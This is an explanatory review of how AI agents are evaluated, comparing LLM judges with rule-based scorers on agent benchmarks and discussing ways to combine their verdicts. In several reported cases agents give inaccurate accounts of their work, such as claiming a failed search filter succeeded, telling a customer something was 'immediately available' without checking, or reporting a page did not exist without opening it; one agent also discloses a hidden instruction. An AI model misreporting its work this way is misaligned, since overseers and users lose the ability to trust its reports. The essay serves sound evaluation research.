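Most of these tests compare two chatbot answers. An evaluator who grades each agent run separately has no answer order to swap, so leniency is usually the greater concern. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges each approved more responses than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items. Three of the four were also more lenient than the clinicians' consensus.

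A more specific rubric can help. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested one on customer-service runs from τ-bench. A standard judging method wrongly passed nine failed runs, and the new rubric passed six of those nine. Both methods wrongly failed the same eight good runs. In one of the three failed runs that only the new rubric caught, the agent told a customer that a certificate was "immediately available" without having verified the order. Three runs are too few to show how much the rubric would help elsewhere.

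LLM judges can be too lenient or too strict when a criterion is only partly met. Peng and colleagues give a condensed example in which the criterion was that the agent should not reveal its instructions. The agent rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed a hidden instruction in its refusal, and the judge passed the run because the agent had refused. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were too strict. When human experts marked a criterion as satisfied, the three LLM judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, which the paper attributes to different readings of partial fulfilment. An explicit rule about partial credit at least gives people and judges the same standard to apply.

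### Consistent but wrong

Norman and colleagues gave 16 judges the same comparisons several times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But it favoured one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would favour each position equally often. Its agreement with the labels in JudgeBench, which mark the objectively correct answer, was also low, with a kappa of only 0.29. All the tests used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, which made high repeatability easy to achieve.

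Norman and colleagues found GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 almost equally good at judging MT-Bench comparisons, which test agreement with human preferences, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the two models' kappas were 0.31 and 0.88. A team that chose its judge on preference data alone could easily pick one that is poor at recognising correct work.

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question the use of human scores as the standard for LLM judges. They examine four common assumptions about these judges: that they can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale and save money. Researchers usually defend the first by showing that a judge's scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the human scores often rest on vague or inconsistent definitions, so a correlation does not show what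 either set of scores measures.

Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. The original annotators assessed five summaries side by side and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies that used the data to test LLM judges presented summaries singly or in pairs and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study asked the judge to score fluency without defining it. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges substitute their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse one quality with another.

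Their position paper is based on a selective review, so it does not establish how common these faults are. The criticism also applies less to some parts of an agent's run than to others. People can check the database to see whether a refund exists, but they need to define "misled the customer" as carefully as "fluent".

### Judges with and without the source

No rubric can make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect by giving the same judges the same texts with and without the source material. In one case, a user wanted to know what it typically costs to build a second storey onto a home, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give an average. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave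 a price range per square foot.

The clearest comparison uses 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues report that three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing would score 0.5.

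A more expensive judge did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the three, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but without the document the three models' scores differed by at most 0.022. The comparison covers only three models, so a stronger model might still do better, for instance if its training had covered the facts in question.

A judge cannot spot a contradiction with a text it hasn't been given, but in the experiments judges gave confident verdicts anyway. On news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones.

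Giving a judge a reference answer had opposite effects on two tasks. For the news summaries, adding a good human-written summary beside the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. Many different summaries of an article can be correct, and the judge apparently penalised true sentences that the reference omitted. On factual questions with a single correct answer, the judge reached 0.919 with a reference alone, compared with 0.852 with the source material. In the refund case, a reference could safely state the correct amount, but an example of a good conversation might lead the judge to penalise honest replies that are worded differently.

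Kumar and colleagues then let a model revise its answers using the judge's feedback. Depending on the task, the uninformed judge did not see the instructions, the source material or the arithmetic problem. They scored the instruction-following and arithmetic results with a program, and the answers to factual questions by automatic comparison with the known answers.

| After one revision | Constraints satisfied (instructions) | Correct answers (factual questions) | Correct solutions (arithmetic) |
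|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No feedback, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following task, uninformed feedback was worse than none. It led the model to break 331 constraints it had satisfied and fix only 90. When Kumar and colleagues continued for three rounds on a smaller sample, the share of satisfied constraints fell each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

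Few deployed judges would see none of the instructions, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed constraints, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The share of satisfied constraints still fell by 8 percentage points. The other two tasks give weaker evidence. On factual questions, uninformed feedback did about as much harm as a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic it did much less harm than that request.

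The study's authors, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their thresholds, though 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the quantitative predictions derived from the authors' theory failed. The contrast between informed and uninformed judges was among the results that held. The authors kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when they were written.

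### When a judge sees only the agent's reply

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the same problem on a simulated refund desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program then inserted one fault into each copy of those runs, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

A judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model received only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four groups, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often. The text it received was identical in both cases, so it could not tell the faulty runs from the correct ones.

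Given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. It still missed most false promises. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge flagged one of the promises every time it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. An evaluator who cares about both procedure and honesty should probably ask the judge about each separately. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model flagged every correct run, so access to the steps is not enough if the judge cannot use them. Mohammadi tested only two small models on artificial faults, so the results may not carry over to stronger judges or to the errors real agents make.

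*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case with stronger judges. An agent working with a simulated company's records had to find out whether someone named Jamie had helped create a page on Confluence, the company's wiki, on a certain date. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and reported that there was none. Flynt gave the question and the agent's written answer to two models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

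Neither judge had the record of tool calls or the correct answer, so neither could check whether the agent had made the search. GroundEval, Flynt's deterministic scorer, had both. It scored the answer 0.000, the search 0.273 and the whole run 0.191. The case shows how persuasive an unsupported answer can be to a judge that sees nothing else. Flynt did not test an LLM judge with the same evidence as GroundEval, so the case does not show that a program is better than such a judge. A simple comparison with the correct answer would also have caught this error.

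Flynt, listed as an independent researcher, has a stake in the result because he created both GroundEval, which he presents as a replacement for LLM judges, and the simulation that supplied the test data. The code is published under an account called tenurehq.

### Long transcripts

A judge with the full record still has to find the relevant parts. Peng and colleagues asked 18 models whether agents' work met individual criteria and compared the verdicts with human labels. On research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. On coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, the best reached 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were close to human level on both. Many other judges' accuracy dropped much more on the coding transcripts, and criteria about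 tool use were among the hardest to judge. Length may not be the only reason, since coding transcripts also include failed attempts and repairs that are absent from reports.

Some errors depend on the path the agent took, such as paying the refund before verifying the customer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around dependencies between steps. It contains 305 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer, divided into 2,814 subgoals that mostly have to be completed in order. For every step of the agents' runs, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

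LLM judges then answered the same questions. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and weight "yes" and "no" answers equally.

| Question about each step | Humans | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

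The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completed work but much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion. That can explain only part of the gap, because independent human annotators still agreed well on both. More reasoning did not help with feasibility. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. A judge that misses impossible subgoals may mark an agent down for failing at something no agent could do.

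Long runs can also exceed a judge's input limits. The full record of a desktop run could include hundreds of screenshots and take up to 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled such requests in this study, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the text. Evaluators using the other models would have to shorten or divide the record.

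Shortening what a judge reads can work when the evidence is in one place. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the source, kept 98% of its recall and raised slightly more false alarms. Agent runs are harder to shorten because some criteria concern things that never happened. To establish that an agent never verified a customer, a judge needs either every tool call or a reliable list of them. If shortening removes the only verification call, a correct run will look like a violation.

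Dividing the run avoids the size limit, but a judge that sees only the steps so far can't account for later corrections. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, the judge grades each step separately, using only what the agent knew at that point. A live monitor would have the same information, and the judge can flag a bad action before later steps obscure it. But if an agent refunds the shoes by mistake and reverses the payment two steps later, the judge should still flag the refund, and someone has to decide whether the run as a whole failed.

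## What happens when both kinds of scorer grade the same runs

When a program and an LLM judge disagree about whether a run succeeded, one of them is wrong. Finding out which one requires reference labels, preferably from people who have not seen either verdict, because counting disagreements does not show this.

### Web agents: strict rules and lenient judges

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 transcripts of agents using websites. The agents ran on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) and attempted tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to office software for IT staff. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and recorded reasoning to decide whether each run had succeeded. As a check, a second annotator labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

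Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmarks' official rules and with 12 LLM judges. The most precise judge used GPT-4o and read the agent's actions, its reasoning and a text version of the final web page.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | False fails per 100 successful runs | False passes per 100 successful runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 44 | 11 |
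| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 17 | 36 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Of every 100 successful runs, the rules passed about 56. Those 56 made up 83.8% of everything the rules passed, so the rules passed about 67 runs, including 11 that had failed. By the same calculation, the judge passed 119 runs, including 36 that had failed.

The two scorers therefore made almost the same number of errors, 55 and 53, but mostly in opposite directions. Lù and colleagues treat precision as the more important figure because developers use judges to select successful runs as training examples. With this judge, three in ten of those examples would be failed runs. Neither scorer measures ability well. Where the experts counted 100 successes, the rules counted 67 and the judge counted 119.

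Whole-string matching caused some of the rules' false fails. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park.

The judge often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. One agent, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, found the product but stopped after adding it to the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

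Such errors can also put agents in the wrong order. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic scorers put GPT-4o behind, so averaging their scores would not have corrected the order. Each figure comes from at most 100 runs, so the nine-point lead is uncertain, but the rules underestimated GPT-4o by much more (almost 17 points) than Qwen2.5-VL (four points).

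### A judge that passed almost everything

Im made a similar comparison on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 90 tasks, three times in each of four setups, for a total of 2,160 runs. Three of the setups added safeguards that checked an action before it changed the database. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the customer's situation and the transcript, including tool calls, but not the company's policy or the answer key that the benchmark's own scoring used.

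| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge and the benchmark agreed on 56.2% of runs. Kappa for this table is only 0.07, so they agreed little more often than they would have by chance. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and almost 96% of runs overall.

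When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its disagreement with the benchmark was not random variation. But a judge that passes 96% of runs would agree with itself about 92% of the time by chance, which makes the 98.2% weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

Im added a third scorer, the boundary evaluator, which checks only whether the task required a database change and whether the agent made one. A run passes if the two answers match. The check uses no model and needs only one fact from the answer key. In the refund case, it would pass an agent that paid $160 instead of $100, because a refund was due. If the customer had asked for a refund on the shoes alone, it would fail an agent that paid one, because none was due.

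To find out which scorer was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the answer key or any scorer's verdict. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im chose runs from different patterns of disagreement and weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

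On whether the agent handled the request correctly, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. The benchmark wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%. These estimates imply that the benchmark was right about at least three-quarters of the 929 runs that it failed and the judge passed. Most of the benchmark's errors were runs it wrongly failed, which is the kind of error that faulty answer keys like those in the airline tasks would produce.

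### What a stronger judge changed

Im also gave three judges the full transcripts of the 120 labelled runs, with and without the policy. The false passes and false fails below are estimated shares of all runs, and the last two columns are counts from the labelled sample. A forbidden change is one the task did not call for and the annotators judged wrong.

| Scorer | False passes | False fails | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
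|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.5% | 1.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 38.5% | 0.0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.1% | 5.3% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 34.0% | 4.4% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0 | 40 |

The boundary evaluator was almost certain to catch the 11 forbidden changes, because what it checks is part of how the group was defined. The judges' results are more informative. The two GPT-4.1 models passed nearly all of these runs even with the policy in the prompt, so a lack of information does not explain their leniency.

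GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, made far fewer false passes without the policy, and its errors were evenly balanced between false passes and false failures. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Its verdicts matched the labels on 73.7% of runs, compared with 76.6% for the boundary evaluator, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark's own scoring matched the labels on 81.8%.

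Adding the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it failed 40 of the 55 runs the annotators considered fully correct, though it also caught every forbidden change.

Some of those 40 may reflect a difference in standards. The annotators had agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even when the agent had corrected a misstep to get there. A judge with the full policy might reasonably fail a run for the misstep. The annotators also found compliance hard to judge, and their kappa was only 0.31 after a second attempt. None of the four scorers in the main comparison matched their compliance labels better than a rule that calls every run compliant.

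The study covers only two kinds of customer service, uses judges from one company, and includes only 11 forbidden changes. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other was a colleague who had no part in designing the study. His main results held when he used only the labels they had independently agreed on.

### Rules that a judge could read but not apply

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on violations that a program can detect. The benchmark has 300 tasks, many in simulated services such as email, scheduling and finance. Scoring uses the transcript, the services' own logs, and a record of the final state. Programs check whatever the designers could write as a rule, and an LLM judge scores the rest.

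Ye and colleagues compared this pipeline with a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on more than 2,000 runs by agents built on five models. The judge received the grading program's source code and the whole transcript, including every tool call. It lacked only the service logs and the final state.

Two computer science PhD students then reviewed each problem that the pipeline had flagged and the judge had missed. They had all the evidence but did not know which scorer had flagged the case. In the table, a recovery problem means the agent did not recover properly from a tool error.

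| | Flagged by pipeline | Missed by judge | Reviewers sided with pipeline | Reviewers sided with judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety violations | 27 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Recovery problems | 118 | 15 | 13 | 1 |

The published percentages leave one recovery case unaccounted for. Even so, the reviewers clearly favoured the pipeline.

Ye and colleagues found that the missing logs did not explain the judge's errors. When given the complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations and one more recovery problem than before. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 50 clean runs, up from none.

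The two scorers differed because the program ran the check. A safety rule in this benchmark forbids an action unless some condition holds. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Messaging any of them without asking first breaks the rule. The program compares the recorded tool calls with the rule and reports a match. The judge had the same rule and calls, but it did not apply the rule reliably and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. The judge did better on recovery problems, which often leave a visible error code in the transcript.

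Ye and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the comparison to 14 models. The judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations (39%, 95% confidence interval 29% to 49%). They used only Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and a stronger model might apply the rules more reliably. Gemini 3 Flash did well on open-ended criteria, where its scores exactly matched human scores on about 95% of 200 items.

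These miss rates count only problems the pipeline found, so a violation that no rule covered would not appear in them. The reviewers also checked 50 cases that both scorers had cleared and disagreed with the scorers on 2. Fifty cases are too few to estimate how often both scorers miss the same problem. But across 2,000 runs, even a 2% rate would mean 40 undetected problems, more than the 27 safety violations the pipeline found.

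### Same ranking, different verdicts

A team that only wants to know which agent is best may not need every verdict to be right. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs and an LLM judge ranked ten models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The benchmark has 600 tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information, and the agent under test has to work out what is true and act on it. Programs score 1,147 of the checks and the judge scores 2,137.

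A program and a judge never grade the same criterion, so this figure does not show that they agree on individual verdicts. In one task, a manager presses for immediate access to company data, but an image of the permissions table shows that two of the three approvals do not match the request. The program checks whether the agent opened the image. The judge checks whether the agent's message to the manager reported the mismatch and refused access.

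The 0.90 correlation also leaves out judged checks that an agent never reached because it ran out of steps. If those count as failures, the correlation calculated from the published pass rates is only about 0.70. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, drops from second to eighth of the ten models on the judged checks.

Lai and colleagues did not test their judge against human labels, only against two other models, with kappas of at least 0.90.

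Even if two scorers grade the same criterion, they can rank agents identically and still disagree about many runs. Suppose a scorer passes a share *a* of failed runs and fails a share *b* of successful ones. An agent with a true success rate of *p* then receives this score:

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

If *a* and *b* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a better agent always gets a higher score, so the ranking is correct even though the scores are not. In the invented example below, the program is strict and the judge is lenient.

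| True success rate | Program (a = 5%, b = 40%) | Judge (a = 40%, b = 5%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 38% | 73% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| 40% | 27% | 62% |

Both scorers put the three agents in the right order, so their rankings correlate perfectly. But if their errors are independent, they agree on any given run, successful or failed, with a probability of only 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59, which is close to the 56.2% that Im measured. The errors also shrink the difference between the best and worst agents from 20 points to 11, so an evaluator needs more runs to detect it.

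The ranking is reliable only if the scorer's errors affect all agents equally, and on WebArena they did not. The rule-based success rate was 89% of the experts' rate for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 61% for GPT-4o. Differences in style could cause such a gap, since exact matching rejects more correct answers from an agent that writes full sentences than from one that gives only the name.

### When the usual errors reverse

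Across these studies, programs that require an exact result tended to fail good runs, while judges reading a transcript tended to pass bad ones, though both tendencies can vary.

Rules work well when a task has one well-defined result. Lù and colleagues found that on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, the official rules passed 92% of the successful runs and none of the failed ones. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web for answers, the rules passed only one of the eight successful runs and also passed three failed ones.

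A scoring program is lenient when it checks too little. Im's boundary evaluator made 11 times as many false passes as false fails because it doesn't check what the agent wrote to the database. METR's study with maintainers showed that unit tests can be lenient in the same way if the standard is whether a project would accept the code.

Judges can become too strict when a task has many parts. On WorkArena++, which combines several office tasks into one, the GPT-4o judge marked 44% of successful runs as failures, and its false fails outnumbered its false passes. It put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 11.5%, while the experts put it at 18.4%.

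A judge's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. Lù and colleagues asked their judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. The GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the runs in which experts saw such actions, but only 8% of its flags were correct. It flagged far too many runs for side effects, even though it was too lenient when grading the same transcripts for success.

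A model judging without the relevant evidence can wrongly reject or wrongly approve. Im's safeguards included a model that had to approve each change to the database before the agent could make it. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly for lack of confirmation of the order's status. The status was in a tool result, at character 950, but the safeguard gave the model only the first 800 characters. The run failed because the change was never made, but the LLM judge read the polite conversation and passed the run. GPT-4.1 mini was both the safeguard model and the judge.

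## Rules for combining checks and judgments

A team that uses both a program and a judge usually wants one verdict per run, so it needs a rule for combining their results. Anthropic names three options: a weighted score that must reach a threshold, a binary rule that requires every grader to pass, and a hybrid of the two. Recent benchmarks use several other rules. In the list below, P is the program's verdict, J is the judge's verdict, and S_rule and S_llm are their scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

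```
All must pass:    PASS if P = pass and J = pass, otherwise FAIL

Either may pass:  PASS if P = pass or J = pass, otherwise FAIL

Mandatory check:  FAIL if P = fail
                  otherwise PASS if S_llm ≥ cut-off, else FAIL

Weighted sum:     S = λ·S_rule + (1 − λ)·S_llm
                  PASS if S ≥ cut-off, otherwise FAIL

Cascade:          return P if P = pass or P = fail
                  return J if P = unsettled

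Audit:            return P if P and J agree
                  otherwise return a person's ruling
```

### Requiring both or accepting either

In the refund case, the program checks whether the money is correct and the judge checks whether the agent told the customer the truth. A run succeeds only if both are true, so the "all must pass" rule follows from the definition of success. The rule prevents a strong result on one criterion from hiding a failure on another.

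A rule that requires a run to pass every check wrongly fails more good runs as checks are added. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good runs, and the errors are independent, the rule fails about 40% of them.

The "either may pass" rule is useful when the program is too strict about form. If a string match rejects a correct answer because the agent wrote a full sentence, the judge can still pass it. But the judge can also pass any run that the program correctly failed, so the combination makes at least as many false passes as the more lenient scorer alone.

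Accepting alternative answers is safer than accepting alternative scorers, because someone can verify each answer in advance. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests web agents on copies of websites in six designs, most modelled on past eras of the web. Its scoring programs require every check on a task to pass, but a check can list several acceptable answers.

### A worked example

The calculation is different when the program and the judge answer the same question, such as whether the run succeeded. Its inputs can be the web-agent figures from Lù and colleagues, in which the official rules have 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall, and the GPT-4o judge has 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall.

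Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs truly succeed. The rules pass 168 of the successes and 32 of the 700 failures, a false-pass rate of 4.6%. The judge passes 249 successes and 108 failures, a false-pass rate of 15.4%. These rates depend on the assumed share of successes. If half the runs succeeded, the same precision and recall would imply false-pass rates of 10.8% for the rules and 36% for the judge.

If the two scorers' errors are independent, both pass a failed run 0.7% of the time (0.046 × 0.154) and a successful run 46% of the time (0.559 × 0.831). At least one passes a failed run 19% of the time and a successful run 93% of the time.

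The last two columns of the table show an extreme alternative, in which the judge also passes every failed run that the rules wrongly pass. The bottom row assumes that people resolve every disagreement correctly.

| Rule | Successes passed (of 300) | Failures passed (of 700) | Precision | Failures passed, errors overlap | Precision, errors overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official rules alone | 168 | 32 | 84% | 32 | 84% |
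| Judge alone | 249 | 108 | 70% | 108 | 70% |
| Both must pass | 139 | 5 | 97% | 32 | 81% |
| Either may pass | 278 | 135 | 67% | 108 | 72% |
| People rule on disagreements | 278 | 5 | 98% | 32 | 90% |

If the check and the judge make independent errors, requiring both to pass a run removes most of the false passes but also rejects more than half of the successes. That could suit a team selecting training examples, which can do without some good runs. It is a poor way to estimate an agent's success rate, because it gives 14% when the true rate is 30%. Accepting a pass from either one gives 41%.

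When the judge accepts the same failures as the rules, requiring a run to pass both doesn't improve precision. The same 32 failures pass, and the judge rejects 28 good runs that the rules accepted, so precision falls below the rules' 84%. Even if the judge rejected none of those good runs, precision would only stay at 84%.

Partial overlap also matters, because a correlation of 0.2 between the two scorers' errors on failed runs would raise the joint false-pass rate from 0.7% to 2.2%. Different models often make the same mistakes, and a program and a judge can too. For example, the expected words in a reply can lead both a substring match and a judge to pass it, even when the agent hasn't done the work.

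### Checks that no judgment can override

A run that fails a mandatory check fails overall. Unlike with "all must pass", the judge can still give a graded score on the other criteria, and the designer can still average several of them. A mandatory check suits requirements such as verifying the customer's identity before paying a refund. It protects against the kind of leniency that Ye and colleagues found in their judge.

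A softer version caps the score instead of reducing it to zero. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can handle faulty scientific data, verify analyses and propose hypotheses. In one task, the agent must measure how much of a stretch of DNA carries a certain chemical mark. A standard tool on its default setting runs without an error but reports 3.4 million base pairs instead of 6.4 million. An agent that reports the low figure without qualification scores 0 out of 3, and one that wrongly declares the data unusable can score at most 1.

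On this task, Claude Opus 5 chose the right setting and named the trap, but it reported the wrong result, 28.2 million base pairs. It received no credit for correctness and a final score of 50 out of 100. Huang and colleagues call this an accuracy cap, which prevents credit for spotting the trap from making up for a wrong result.

The protection is only partial. The task score is an average of four parts, so two full marks and two zeros give 50. A reader who sees only the task score can't tell this run from one that got the measurement right but missed the trap. A truly mandatory check on the measurement would have failed the run.

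When a check is mandatory, no judge can correct its errors. For example, the refund program described earlier wrongly fails an agent that pays the $100 in two instalments. Anthropic gives a real example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because a rigid check rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

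Mandatory checks should therefore be few, and evaluators should test them on valid runs that take unusual routes. Anthropic generally advises against requiring a set sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches the designer did not foresee. Verifying identity before payment is a reasonable exception, since the shop's policy requires that order.

### Weighted sums

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, use a weighted sum to grade agents that operate a simulated Android phone. Some of the tasks depend on the user's habits, such as ordering lunch for someone who dislikes spicy food. For each task, the score is

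S = λ·S_rule + (1 − λ)·S_llm

where λ is between 0 and 1. Programs check facts such as the recipient of a message or the time of an alarm, and a judge scores matters such as how well the result fits the user's preferences. A task that programs can check completely has λ = 1, and a purely semantic one has λ = 0. In between, the judge gets more weight as more of the requirements depend on preferences.

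A weighted sum records partial progress, which a single pass-or-fail result discards. Anthropic recommends partial credit for this reason. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a developer would want to see the difference.

The trouble starts when the sum decides whether the run passed. Suppose the shop sets λ to 0.3, has the judge score clarity and tone, and passes any run that scores at least 0.6:

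| Run | S_rule | S_llm | S | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Agent pays the refund but explains it curtly | 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | Fail |
| Agent never pays the refund but is warm and clear | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 | Pass |

The run that gave the customer no money passes, while the run that gave the customer the right amount fails. Raising λ above 0.4 would solve this case, because a perfect judge score would then contribute less than the cut-off of 0.6. In general, if 1 − λ is below the cut-off, any run with an S_rule of 0 fails regardless of the judge's score.

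That safeguard disappears if the program also gives partial credit. Suppose it checks three things: that the agent verified the customer, that it did not refund the shoes, and that it refunded the coat. An agent that passes the first two checks but never refunds the coat gets an S_rule of 0.67. With the same warm conversation, its total is 0.83. The agent would pass even with λ = 1, when the judge has no influence.

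Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes a low score harder to offset. Huang and colleagues combine an agent's scores for data, analysis and hypotheses using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), so a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. For the refund, a weighted version would be S_rule^λ × S_llm^(1−λ), which is 0 if S_rule is 0. But if partial credit raises S_rule to 0.67, the result is 0.82, almost the same as the ordinary sum, so a missing refund needs its own mandatory check.

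Chen and colleagues avoid much of the problem by counting a task as a success only if its score exceeds 0.99. This makes the weighted sum work almost like an "all must pass" rule. On the harder preference tasks, an agent built on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had an average score of 0.60 but a success rate of 9.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average score of 0.80 and a success rate of 44.2%.

Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that agents often satisfy some of the user's preferences without completing the whole task. Some of the gap could also come from the judge. With λ = 0.3, a run that passes every program check still needs a judge score above 0.985 to succeed, so a judge that rarely gives full marks would fail good runs.

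To test the scoring, Chen and colleagues had four experts rate 26 runs. The combined score was closer to the experts' average than a score from programs alone was. This supports adding a judge, but the comparison did not include a judge alone, so it does not show how much the programs contribute. A smaller average error also does not establish that the pass/fail verdicts are right.

### Cascades

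In a cascade, a program scores what it can and a judge scores only the rest. Ishmam and Marino divide the work by task. Programs score 229 of their 231 goals, and a GPT-5.1 judge scores the two that require a subjective comparison. A cascade can also divide the work by run. The refund program could return "unsettled" for two $50 payments instead of failing the run, and a judge could then check whether the policy allows split refunds.

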